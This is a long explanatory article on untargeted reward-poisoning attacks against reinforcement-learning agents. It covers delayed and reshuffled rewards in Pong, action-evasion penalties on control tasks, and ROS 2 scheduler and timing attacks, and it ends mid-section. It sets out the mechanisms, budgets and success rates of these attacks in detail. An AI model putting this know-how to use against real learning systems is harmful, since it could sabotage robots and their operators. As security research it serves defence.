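# Untargeted reward poisoning in reinforcement learning: how delayed and reshuffled rewards stop an agent from learning

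## How rewards teach an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The program uses these rewards to judge how well it is doing, so anyone who can interfere with them can interfere with its learning. Such interference during training is called reward poisoning. A poisoning attack is untargeted if it succeeds whenever the learner ends up performing badly, whatever the learner then does. The attacker does not need to falsify the rewards. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that kept agents from learning the Atari games Pong and Breakout by delivering true rewards a few steps late or out of order. These attacks may work because of how a learner uses a reward when it arrives.

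### Pong as a decision problem

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) sets out the standard terms. A program, called the agent, interacts with an environment in discrete time steps. At each step, the environment is in some state, and the agent takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses its actions according to a rule called its policy. Learning means finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

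Pong is a simple table tennis game with two paddles and a ball. In the version in the Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The agent has six possible actions, but several have the same effect, so it can only move up, move down or stay put. A single screen image does not show which way the ball is travelling, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the last four images as the state. Their agent chose a new action on every fourth image and repeated it in between, which is about fifteen decisions a second at 60 images a second.

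The reward is the change in the score: +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 at every other step. An episode is one complete game, which ends when either side reaches 21 points.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Most learners discount it, which means that they multiply a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

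$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) uses $\gamma = 0.99$ for Atari games. At that setting, a point twenty steps away counts for about 0.82, and a point a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37.

In Pong, an agent scores points well after the strokes that earn them. It returns the ball at a good angle, and perhaps twenty steps later the ball slips past the other paddle. Nothing the agent did in between affected the result. Working out which earlier action earned a reward is the problem of credit assignment, which Pignatelli and colleagues trace back to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. Delay makes this hard because it obscures whether a reward came from good play or good luck. The delay in Pong is fairly short, and Mnih and colleagues point out that feedback on an action can take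 many thousands of steps to arrive.

### The one-step target

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, copes with this delay by looking only one step ahead. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$: the return it can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. Correct estimates would satisfy the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. Q-learning turns the equation into a procedure. After each step, with $r$ the reward just received and $s'$ the next state, the learner computes the one-step target

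$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Suppose the ball is about to pass the opponent. The best action is to stay put, and its estimated value is 0.80. The ball goes past, so $r = 1$, and a new rally begins in which the best action has an estimated value of 0.10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 1.099. This example uses $\alpha = 0.1$ for easy arithmetic, though Atari learners use far smaller steps. The estimate rises by a tenth of the gap to the target, from 0.80 to about 0.83.

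The step just before that one brought no reward, and the learner values it at 0.50. Its next state is the one whose estimate has just gone up, so its target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.83, or about 0.82, and its estimate moves from 0.50 to about 0.53. Its value rose only because the value after it had risen, a process called bootstrapping.

Credit moves backwards in this way, one step per update. If all the estimates in a table start at zero and an agent repeatedly plays the same winning rally, with updates in the order of play, the first win changes only the estimate for the final step. The second win changes the estimate for the step before it, and the stroke that decided the rally first gets credit after about twenty wins. At each update, the only new information about success or failure is the single number $r$. The rest of the target comes from the learner's own estimates.

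### Deep Q-networks

A table does not work for Pong, where the states are images and the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same one twice. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues presented in 2013, replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the last four images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one estimated value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$. The agent finds its first rewards by acting at random, then gradually shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. A later version of DQN added a target network, an older copy of the weights $\theta^-$ that supplies the next-state value in the target $y$. Van Hasselt and colleagues refreshed this copy every 10,000 steps, so that the target did not shift with every update.

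DQN stores each step as a record $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from the buffer. Consecutive steps closely resemble each other, and random sampling breaks up these runs of similar steps. The buffer also lets the learner use the same experience more than once. In the set-up of van Hasselt and colleagues, the buffer held a million records and the learner drew 32 of them every four steps, so each record was used in about eight updates on average before newer ones replaced it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) observes that replay frees the learner from processing its experience in the order it occurred. However, replay shuffles whole records, so each reward stays with the state and action it was stored with.

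Double DQN corrects a bias in the target. Estimates always contain errors, and taking the maximum over several of them tends to pick out one that is too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues give a simple case: if $m$ actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum overshoots by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, which is 0.5 for three actions. Bootstrapping then spreads the excess to other states. Double DQN uses the current weights to choose the next action and the older copy to value it:

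$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

Double DQN raised the median score on 49 Atari games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. It only partly corrects overestimation, because the older copy of the network it relies on shares many of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two value functions and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

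The duelling network of Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changes the inside of the network and leaves the learning rule alone. It splits the estimate in two, a value $V(s)$ for being in the state at all and an advantage $A(s,a)$ for each action, and then recombines them:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

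Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The split helps where the choice of action barely matters, as when the ball in Pong is flying away from the agent. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that a trained Double DQN gave states an average value of about 15, but valued the best action only about 0.04 above the second best. When the gap is this small, a little noise in the updates can reorder the actions and abruptly change the policy.

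Sarkar and colleagues attacked a learner that combined both variants. These methods are old for the field but are still commonly taught. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) has a chapter on DQN and another on its successors. All of these methods compute the target by adding the unmodified reward $r$ to an estimate.

### Learning from whole episodes

Policy gradient methods can do without the one-step target. In their simplest form, the agent plays an episode to the end, computes the return $G_t$ that followed each action, and makes each action more or less likely in proportion to that return:

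$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

In the formula, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action the agent took, and $J$ is the expected return, which training is meant to increase.

The whole-episode method assigns credit crudely. If an agent plays a good stroke early in a rally and later misses the ball, the penalty for the miss also counts against the good stroke. Good strokes precede won points more often than lost ones, so these errors average out, but only over thousands of rallies. Q-learning can learn from every step but relies on its own estimates, while the whole-episode method uses only rewards the agent received. A reward counts toward $G_t$ only if it comes at or after the action, and the discount shrinks it slightly with every step between them.

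### Scores in Pong and Breakout

A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the total reward ranges from −21 to +21. A game contains between 21 and 41 non-zero rewards, however long it lasts, and the agent may act for a hundred steps or more between two of them.

Breakout has no opponent. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, scores for each brick destroyed and has five lives, according to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* documentation. The score starts at 0 and never falls, even when the player loses a life. Bricks of different colours are worth different amounts, but Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 during training, so their agent could not tell which bricks were worth more. Most steps bring no reward here too, because the ball has to travel to the wall and back.

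Van Hasselt and colleagues list the following average scores. All but the last row come from the 2015 version of the DQN work.

| Player | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | 1.7 |
| Human tester | 9.3 | 31.8 |
| DQN | 18.9 | 401.2 |
| Double DQN | 21.0 | 375.0 |

The original 2013 paper reports slightly different scores for random play, −20.4 in Pong and 1.2 in Breakout. By either set of figures, a random player scores close to the minimum. It wins roughly one point in every three games of Pong, and in Breakout it hits a brick or two before running out of lives. An agent that still scores about −21 in Pong after long training plays no better than chance. In Breakout an agent can do worse than chance, because the game does not serve the ball until the player presses the fire button, and a policy that never presses it scores 0.

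### The record and the synchrony assumption

A DQN learner keeps only the record $(s, a, r, s')$ from each step of play. The record doesn't include when the reward was computed or which event it was meant to evaluate. The learner treats $r$ as the consequence of taking $a$ in $s$ only because all three are in the same record. Sarkar and colleagues point out that most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume this kind of synchrony, meaning that the reward received at each step results from the state and action recorded at that step.

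The assumption still holds in Pong, even though a point comes some time after the stroke that won it. The +1 is correctly recorded for the step at which the ball gets past the opponent, and bootstrapping carries the credit back to the stroke. In a game emulator the assumption holds almost automatically, because the same program produces the next image and the new score together.

A physical machine has no such guarantee. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to stay in its lane, with a reward that depends on the car's position relative to the lane markings. Software calculates that position from camera and GPS data, and the scheduler, which decides when each task runs, can run the calculation late. If the reward for step 100 arrives at step 105, the learner stores it with the state and action of step 105. The values in that record are genuine but mismatched, and replay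 will feed it to the network like any other record.

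## What makes a reward-poisoning attack untargeted

A Q-learner stores whatever reward it receives with the current state and action. Anyone who controls the reward channel, the path a reward takes from its computation to the learner, can therefore make the learner store a wrong reward. Whether the attack is targeted or untargeted depends on what the attacker wants the agent to learn from the wrong rewards.

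Sarkar and colleagues write both goals as formulas. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that the agent learns from a poisoned stream of rewards, and let $Q_T$ be the value estimates that the same training would have produced without interference. The untargeted attacker looks for the stream that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$Q_T\big(s,\,\tilde\pi(s)\big)$$

Here $\tilde\pi(s)$ is the action the poisoned agent takes in state $s$, so the quantity is the value, by honest estimates, of what the agent does. The formula names no particular action. A targeted attacker starts from a set $f(s)$ of wanted actions for each state, and succeeds if the poisoned estimates $\tilde Q$ rank one of them first wherever the agent would otherwise have done something else:

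$$\max_{a \in f(s)} \tilde Q(s,a) > \max_{a \notin f(s)} \tilde Q(s,a)$$

In Pong, an untargeted attack succeeds if the agent plays badly in any way, whether its paddle sits in a corner, twitches at random or moves away from the ball. A targeted attack might require the paddle to stay still in certain states, and it would then fail if the paddle moved in those states, even if the agent lost every game.

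Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, make the same distinction at the level of whole policies. Their untargeted attacker minimizes the learned policy's expected total reward, while their targeted attacker minimizes the distance between that policy and one chosen in advance. In computer security, the US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly separates attacks on a system's availability, which deny people reliable use of it, from attacks on its integrity, which make its output serve the attacker's objective. Untargeted poisoning is closest to an attack on availability, since an agent that never learns is useless.

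### Why failure is the easier goal

An attacker who makes the agent learn one particular bad policy has also met the untargeted goal. The easiest untargeted attack is therefore never harder than the easiest targeted attack aimed at a bad policy, and there are many bad policies. In Pong, even random play is nearly as bad as possible, so an attacker who can change what the agent learns has little need to choose a particular policy.

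Some particular policies, by contrast, can be installed only by changing the rewards a great deal. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied environments whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of a set of features. For a given target policy, they compute a margin $\epsilon^*$, the largest lead that false rewards can give the target's action over every alternative, in every state the target policy visits, while the target's own actions keep their true rewards. The total change the attacker has to make grows more slowly than the number of training episodes if $\epsilon^*$ is positive, but in proportion to that number if $\epsilon^*$ is zero or negative, even against a standard learner with no defences.

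The same calculation shows what an attacker gains by accepting several actions in each state instead of one. The attacker can promote whichever acceptable action is easiest, and that action has to beat only the unacceptable ones. Each change can raise the margin but cannot lower it. However, the proof covers only sets of policies that visit the same states, so it applies to near variants of a target policy and not to every policy that performs badly.

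Sun and colleagues argue instead that untargeted poisoning is usually harder. An attacker who knows nothing about the environment must first find the worst behaviour, which is as hard as the agent's own learning problem, and then lead the agent to it. They give the example of an attacker who sees that one action gives a smaller immediate reward than another and gets the agent to take it, but that action leads to a much larger reward later.

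The disagreement is mostly about what counts as success. Sun and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the lowest possible reward, which takes a difficult search to achieve. An attacker who only wants the agent to be useless doesn't need that search. In Pong the two goals are nearly the same. Sarkar and colleagues, working on Pong and Breakout, found targeted attacks more challenging than untargeted ones.

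### Noise, bad rewards and finished policies

A reward-poisoning attack is untargeted if it disrupts learning without steering the agent toward a particular behaviour. In an example from *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, the attacker waits until the learner is doing well, then flips the sign of its rewards or shrinks them, so the agent comes to associate good actions with bad results. This differs from random noise because the attacker can choose which rewards to change and in which direction. Random errors that average zero and don't depend on the state or action leave each action's expected reward unchanged, so a Q-learner needs more samples but still heads for the same estimates.

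A fault can still do the same harm as an attack. An attack differs in that someone causes it deliberately, but the learner cannot determine from a stored record whether a wrong reward came from a broken sensor or an enemy.

Under poisoning, the learner receives something other than the reward the environment produced. A badly designed reward is a different problem, because the learner receives exactly the number its designers specified. For example, Mnih and colleagues chose to make all of Breakout's bricks worth the same in training, and the learner received those rewards unaltered. An agent with a badly designed reward may score very well on it while doing something nobody wanted, whereas a successfully poisoned agent scores badly on the designers' own measure.

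An evasion attack is an attack on an agent that has finished training. The attacker alters what the agent sees, for instance by changing a few pixels of a game image, so that it picks a wrong action. The agent's policy does not change, so it plays well again once the attacker stops. Reward poisoning affects the policy the agent learns, so the agent keeps playing badly even when its images are unaltered.

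The boundary between reward poisoning and evasion is less clear for agents that learn in context, which adapt to a new task by reading a record of their recent steps and rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who corrupts a fraction of the rewards such an agent sees at test time. Although this attack happens after training, the agent is still learning from the rewards, so the attack fits the definition of reward poisoning better than that of evasion.

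### Poisoning with knowledge of the learner

Sun and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most work on poisoning reinforcement learners dealt with targeted attacks. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey of attacks and defences, Wu, Wang and colleagues found that most attacks alter what the agent observes and relatively few alter its rewards.

Sun and colleagues built their attack for on-policy learners, which play a batch of steps with their current policy, update the policy using only that batch, and then play again. The attacker intercepts the batch before the update and can alter its rewards (or its states or actions). The attacker can alter only a limited number of batches, and can change each one only by a limited amount.

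The attacker has a limited budget, so it must choose which batches to poison. For each batch, it computes the learner's next update once with clean data and once with poisoned data, then measures the difference between the two resulting policies. It poisons the batch if this difference is large compared with those it has seen before. It also trains its own value network on the true rewards and uses it to choose changes that push the policy towards lower value.

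The experiments covered four policy-gradient learners and five control tasks, with ten runs of each. The attack lowered rewards more than random changes of the same size did. It still worked, though less well, when the attacker had to guess the learner's current policy by imitating its updates. Random changes often had little effect and sometimes helped the learner. Sun and colleagues attributed this to the uncertainty of the environment, because a push in the wrong direction can lead the agent somewhere better.

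### Training the agent in a false environment

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume a much more limited attacker. The attacker does not know the learning algorithm, the network's weights or how the environment responds to actions. It sees each state, action and reward as they occur, but lacks the memory or computing power to learn from them.

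Their solution relies on the learner being good at its job. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the formal description of an environment: its states, its actions, the rule for moving between states, and its rewards. The attacker invents a second MDP that is identical except for its reward function. Whenever the environment pays the true reward $r_t$, the attacker adds

$$\Delta_t = \hat r_t - r_t$$

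so that the learner receives the false reward $\hat r_t$. Xu and colleagues call this an adversarial MDP attack. From the learner's side nothing is inconsistent: it is training in a stable environment with fixed rules. A competent algorithm will find a nearly optimal policy for that environment, whichever algorithm it is, and the attacker only has to make sure that this policy is a bad one in the real environment.

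The attacker's budget consists of $C$, the number of training steps with altered rewards, and $B$, the largest change to any single reward. The experiments add a limit $E$ on the total change within one episode. An attack is $(V,B,C)$-efficient if it uses a budget of $B$ and $C$ and leaves the agent with an expected score of $V$, so the attacker wants all three numbers to be small. $V$ is the true score of the best policy the agent learns at any point in training. This measure favours the learner because an agent that plays well and later collapses keeps its good score.

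Xu and colleagues compare three ways of filling in the false rewards:

- The uniformly random time attack adds the same amount to the reward at randomly chosen steps, whatever the agent is doing.
- Action evasion picks a policy at random and subtracts a penalty whenever the agent does what that policy would do.
- Action inducing also picks a policy at random, but penalizes the agent whenever it does anything else.

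When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the attacker treats two actions as the same if they are within a set distance of each other.

Evasion and inducing require altering few rewards because the agent receives its true rewards once it has learned to avoid the penalized actions. If a competent learner strays from the best actions of the false environment on a small share $\delta$ of its steps, the attacker alters about $\delta T$ rewards in $T$ steps of training. In the car-driving task MountainCar, Xu and colleagues saw agents almost stop taking penalized actions after the first few rounds of training.

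Flipping the sign of every reward makes the worst real policy the best one in the false environment, so it seems like a more natural attack. But the attacker can never stop flipping, because even the actions the attacker wants need a false reward to look good. With a budget of 1% of steps, reward flipping did about as little damage as corruption at random times.

### When random additions change nothing

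The random-time attack fails for a reason that takes only a line of algebra. Suppose the attacker adds an amount $c$ to each reward with probability $p$. A policy $\pi$ that truly scores $V^\pi$ in episodes of average length $L^\pi$ will then appear to score

$$\hat V^\pi = V^\pi + p\,c\,L^\pi$$

The policy affects the extra term only through episode length. If all episodes are equally long, every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. If better policies have longer episodes, a positive $c$ increases their lead, as does a negative $c$ if better policies finish sooner. Xu and colleagues prove that the attack is trivial in all these cases, meaning that the agent's expected score does not drop below what a competent learner would reach without the attack.

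Raising rewards can do harm, but only if the corruption is heavy. In MountainCar the agent loses a point at every step until the car gets out of a valley, and the episode stops after 200 steps. A good policy takes about 100 steps and scores −100, while one that never gets out scores −200. Failure looks better than success only if the additions average more than one point per step. The experiments capped any single change at 2.5 points, so altering 4% of the steps adds at most 0.1 per step on average. The apparent scores then become −90 and −180, and getting out of the valley still scores much better.

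Xu and colleagues saw both effects in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum as fast as it can. When they removed the cap on altered steps, negative additions left a duelling network performing optimally, while larger positive ones did more damage. A random addition gives the agent no false information about which action was good, unlike a true reward that lands on the wrong step.

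### Results on eight control tasks

The study tested six algorithms on eight standard control tasks. Four tasks have a short list of actions: CartPole (balancing a pole), LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), MountainCar and Acrobot. In the other four, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer, the agent controls the joints of a simulated body. Two of the algorithms were DQN variants, including the double duelling learner that Sarkar and colleagues also attacked. The others were DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, which handle continuous actions. The share of altered steps ranged from a fraction of one per cent to 20%, depending on the task, and each score is an average over ten runs.

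Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, shows what the budget means in practice. Training lasted 600,000 steps, so a limit of 1% allowed 6,000 altered rewards. Each could change by up to 25, in a task where a very good agent earns about 4 per step. Within one episode of at most 1,000 steps the changes could add up to 2,500, enough for 100 full penalties. Xu and colleagues report these scores for the best policy learned:

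| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, random-time | 3580 | 3524 | 3482 | 3021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3443 | 2845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3452 | 3072 | 963 | 1501 |
| SAC, random-time | 3468 | 3414 | 3355 | 3492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3463 | 3335 | 2220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3397 | 3489 | 2224 | 2901 |

Without an attack, TD3 scored 3502 and SAC 3496. Corrupting rewards at random times made little difference to either. The evasion attack had almost no effect at 0.1% of steps but stopped the agents from learning at 2%. The inducing attack was weaker here, and a bigger budget did not always make it more effective.

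When the attacker's budget runs out, the agent receives the true rewards again. It could in principle then recover, but it would have to retry actions it has learned to avoid. Xu and colleagues see the underlying weakness as the learner's failure, under attack, to sample the good actions often enough to find out that they are good.

Evasion succeeded in Hopper partly because the attacker penalized more than half of the actions available to the agent in any state. An action in Hopper consists of three numbers between −1 and 1, and the penalty applied to every action within a distance of 2 from the chosen one.

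The attacks did not always work. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent performs worse than it does without interference and worse than it does under random-time corruption. On LunarLander, evasion with a random policy failed this test against the double duelling learner. The spacecraft has four possible actions, so penalizing one in each state leaves three, and the agent may well have found a way to land with those. The inducing attack failed against PPO on Swimmer and against the double duelling learner on Acrobot.

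Evasion becomes more dangerous if the attacker already has a good policy for the task and penalizes the agent for following it. This version held a duelling learner on MountainCar to −200 with 4% of steps altered, and the double duelling learner on Acrobot to −500 with 2%, the lowest possible score on each task. However, a black-box attacker is assumed not to have a good policy.

Xu and colleagues also compared their action evasion attack with an older one by Sun and colleagues, using the older attack's code and budget rules. On the Swimmer task, a PPO learner averaged 30.1 per episode over a full training run without an attack. Sun and colleagues' attack lowered this average to 25.5, and action evasion lowered it to 14.8. Action evasion took 136 seconds of computing and Sun and colleagues' attack took 7,050, largely because it has to simulate the learner's updates. Since Xu and colleagues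 tested their own method, on only one task and one learner, the comparison is better evidence about computing time than about which attack is stronger in general.

### A random policy as the target

Action inducing is hard to classify as untargeted because the attacker picks a policy and drives the agent towards it, as in a targeted attack. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) describes a targeted attack that uses similar methods. When the agent has a short list of actions, the attacker subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the agent departs from the chosen policy, as in action inducing, so someone watching the reward channel could not tell the two attacks apart.

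The two differ in what counts as failure. Suppose the agent settles on a different policy that is just as useless as the chosen one. For Xu and Singh, the attack has failed, because they measure how far the agent's actions are from the chosen actions. In the 2022 study, it has succeeded, because only the true score matters. The attacker there could swap the chosen policy for another random one without weakening the attack. Judged by its objective, action inducing is therefore untargeted, since it steers the agent toward a particular policy only to lower the true score.

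The policy the attacker induces only has to perform badly. When Xu and colleagues induced a high-performing policy instead of a random one, the agents learned to play better. A random policy is convenient because it is nearly always bad in these tasks and takes no knowledge to produce. This also answers much of the objection by Sun and colleagues, since the attacker never has to find out what the worst behaviour is.

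How the attacker leads the agent there also matters. Xu and colleagues tried a variant that adds a bonus when the agent follows the random policy, instead of subtracting a penalty when it departs from that policy. In CartPole, the bonus had no effect at any size, while the penalty ruined learning. An agent that keeps the pole up longer has more chances to collect bonuses, so the bonus rewards the skill that the attacker wants to prevent.

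CartPole also shows how little one can tell about an attack's goal from its mechanism. The cart can only go left or right, so penalizing the agent for taking a policy's action is the same as penalizing it for not taking the opposite action. Evasion and inducing are therefore the same attack in CartPole. With more actions they differ, and evasion resembles a targeted attack whose set $f(s)$ contains every action but one. The larger that set is, the less the attacker cares what the agent does, and the closer a targeted attack is to an untargeted one.

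## Attacks that change only when rewards arrive

In the experiments of Xu, Zeng and Singh, the attackers changed the value of a reward. Sarkar and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot change the value but has taken over the machine's scheduler and can delay a reward so that it ends up in the wrong record.

### The reward store

Normally the learner's record for step $t$ contains the reward $r_t$ that the environment produced at that step. Under attack, $r_t$ goes into a store $\mathcal{D}_t$, and the attacker chooses a stored reward $r_t^\alpha$ to put in the record instead:

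$$(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}) \;\rightarrow\; (s_t, a_t, r_t^\alpha, s_{t+1}), \qquad r_t^\alpha \in \mathcal{D}_t$$

The attacker can hold a reward for at most $\delta$ steps, the maximum delay. Sarkar and colleagues used $\delta = 8$ in most of their experiments, which would be about half a second of Pong at fifteen decisions a second. A reward that has waited longer than $\delta$ steps disappears from the store, so the attacker can discard a reward by never choosing it.

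In a reward delay attack, the attacker may release stored rewards in any order, drop them, or release nothing for a while. In a reward shifting attack, the attacker must release rewards in their original order, and releasing one discards every older reward still stored. This restriction models a learner that time-stamps its rewards and can detect any that arrive out of order.

### One reward stream under each attack

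Suppose an agent playing Pong wins a point at step 3 and loses one at step 6. Points in a real game are much further apart. The attacker can delay a reward by up to four steps, and the learner receives 0 at any step when no reward arrives. The table shows what the learner could receive.

| Attack | Rewards at steps 1 to 8 | Total | Order of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, +1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0 | 0 | win, loss |
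| Fixed delay of two steps | 0, 0, 0, 0, +1, 0, 0, −1 | 0 | win, loss |
| Reshuffling | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, +1, 0 | 0 | loss, win |
| Dropping the win | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0 | −1 | loss only |
| Shifting, with a zero dropped | 0, 0, 0, 0, +1, 0, −1, 0 | 0 | win, loss |
| Shifting, with the win dropped | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0 | −1 | loss only |

A fixed delay makes every reward late by the same number of steps, so it preserves the order and spacing of the rewards. It also preserves their total, except that it can push a reward past the end of an episode. A game of Pong, for example, ends with a point, and the learner either never receives the delayed reward for that point or receives it during the next game. Sarkar and colleagues tested a fixed delay of the full $\delta$ steps.

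Reshuffling releases rewards out of order. In the example, the attacker holds the win for four steps and lets the loss through on time, so the learner receives the loss first. The random attack that Sarkar and colleagues used for comparison picks a stored reward at random at every step. Reshuffling doesn't change the total reward unless the attacker also drops a non-zero reward.

Shifting keeps rewards in order but can change the spacing between them. In the fifth row, the attacker delivers the win two steps late, then skips a zero, so the loss arrives only one step late. The win and the loss are now two steps apart instead of three. A fixed delay also keeps rewards in order, so checking only their order would not catch it.

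Someone who monitored only the agent's total reward would miss the fixed delay, the reshuffling and the first kind of shifting. Checking for impossible values would not help either, because the game produced every non-zero reward the learner receives.

### Robot software and late rewards

Sarkar and colleagues ran their experiments on Atari games, but their threat model comes from robots. Their main example is ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), open-source software that runs on top of an operating system such as Linux. A ROS 2 application consists of nodes that exchange messages. Each node has callbacks, pieces of code that run when a message arrives or a timer goes off, and a component called an executor decides when to run them. If a callback computes the reward, the executor controls when the reward arrives.

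ROS 2's standard executors do not always process messages in the order they arrive. According to *Executors*, a page of the official documentation, they roughly follow that order as long as callbacks finish quickly. When callbacks take longer than the gap between messages, the older executors cycle through the message queues. The page also lists the lack of explicit control over execution order as a reason not to use the standard executors for real-time work, though a newer executor uses a first-in, first-out queue.

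Developers who need better timing can write their own executor. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) covers many such replacements, including one that hands each callback directly to the Linux scheduler. *Executors in ROS 2*, a set of slides from the ROS developers' conference, ROSCon, describes the executor as designed to be extended. A non-standard executor is therefore not suspicious in itself. Sarkar and colleagues argue that an attacker inside the ROS software could easily replace the scheduling policy, and that a replacement might go unnoticed for a long time if it was not obviously malicious.

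An attacker could also plausibly get inside a ROS 2 system. *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, by Xia, Gao and Shi, found that 45 of 54 open-source ROS 2 projects used packages from outside developers. *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, by Deng, Xu and colleagues, notes that nobody checks the security of packages that developers upload for others to use. It also reports four flaws in ROS 2's optional security module, and the maintainers adopted its suggested fixes. The weaknesses in both studies mainly let an attacker read or send messages without permission. Neither study showed an attacker going further and controlling another program's executor.

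*Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sain, Adhikary and Dey, 2026) treats the scheduler as secure because untrusted programs do not run with administrator rights. The attacker can only work out when a critical task will run, then overwrite its output just after it finishes. This is nearly the reverse of a reward delay attack, since the attacker changes values but cannot control timing. The paper's assumption is still compatible with an attacker who replaces a ROS 2 executor, because it applies to the operating system's scheduler. A ROS 2 executor is part of an ordinary program, so replacing it may not require administrator rights.

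### Delaying tasks without controlling the scheduler

An attacker can also delay tasks by competing with them for the machine's resources. In *Demo*, Li, Sudvarg and colleagues (2024) used an unprivileged program to slow down the software a drone uses to work out its position. The software took 1.8 times as long on average, and its typical position error rose from under 0.2 metres to 1.5 metres.

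In *Abusing DDS Discovery*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) overloaded ROS 2 by repeatedly creating and destroying nodes. Every new node announces itself to all the others, and handling the announcements takes processor time. In one test, five attacking programs raised the delay in a drone's processing chain from 35 milliseconds to over 250. The optional security module lengthened the delay because encryption adds work. In one comparison, the delay was 193 milliseconds with the module and 63 without it.

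For an agent that makes fifteen decisions a second, an extra 215 milliseconds is a little over three steps. A weaker attacker could therefore cause delays as long as those Sarkar and colleagues studied. But this attacker slows down a whole chain of tasks and cannot choose a particular reward to hold or drop, so the result would be closest to a fixed delay with some random variation.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes a later timing attack that is closer to Sarkar and colleagues' idea. The two papers share an author, Ning Zhang. The attack targets cars that combine camera images with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car's software pairs each image with the lidar scan taken nearest in time. The attacker interferes with the clocks or time stamps, not the data, so the software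 pairs an image with an old scan. Delaying the lidar by one frame cut one detection model's accuracy score for cars from 84.1 to 9.7, while delaying the camera had almost no effect.

In both cases the attacker mismatches genuine data. However, Shahriar and colleagues attacked models that had finished training, so theirs is an evasion attack, not a poisoning attack.

Timing errors in data are also common by accident. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Data-flow Availability*, studied 189 timing bugs in seven open-source robotics projects and found that most came from a mismatch in time between the software's data and the physical world. In one bug, a navigation program combined a robot's latest position with an older map and could plan a wrong path. A late reward on such a robot might look like another such bug, which gives an attacker who could falsify rewards a reason to delay them instead.

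### The attacker's own learning problem

A fixed delay or a random choice from the store takes no intelligence. Sarkar and colleagues also built an attacker that learns which reward to release. They observe that training a DQN is itself a decision process of the kind reinforcement learning deals with. If the learner trains only on its latest record, its current estimates $Q_t$ and that record determine its next estimates. The attacker's state consists of these two things and the contents of the store:

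$$o_t = \big(Q_t,\,(s_t,a_t,r_t,s_{t+1}),\,\mathcal{D}_t\big)$$

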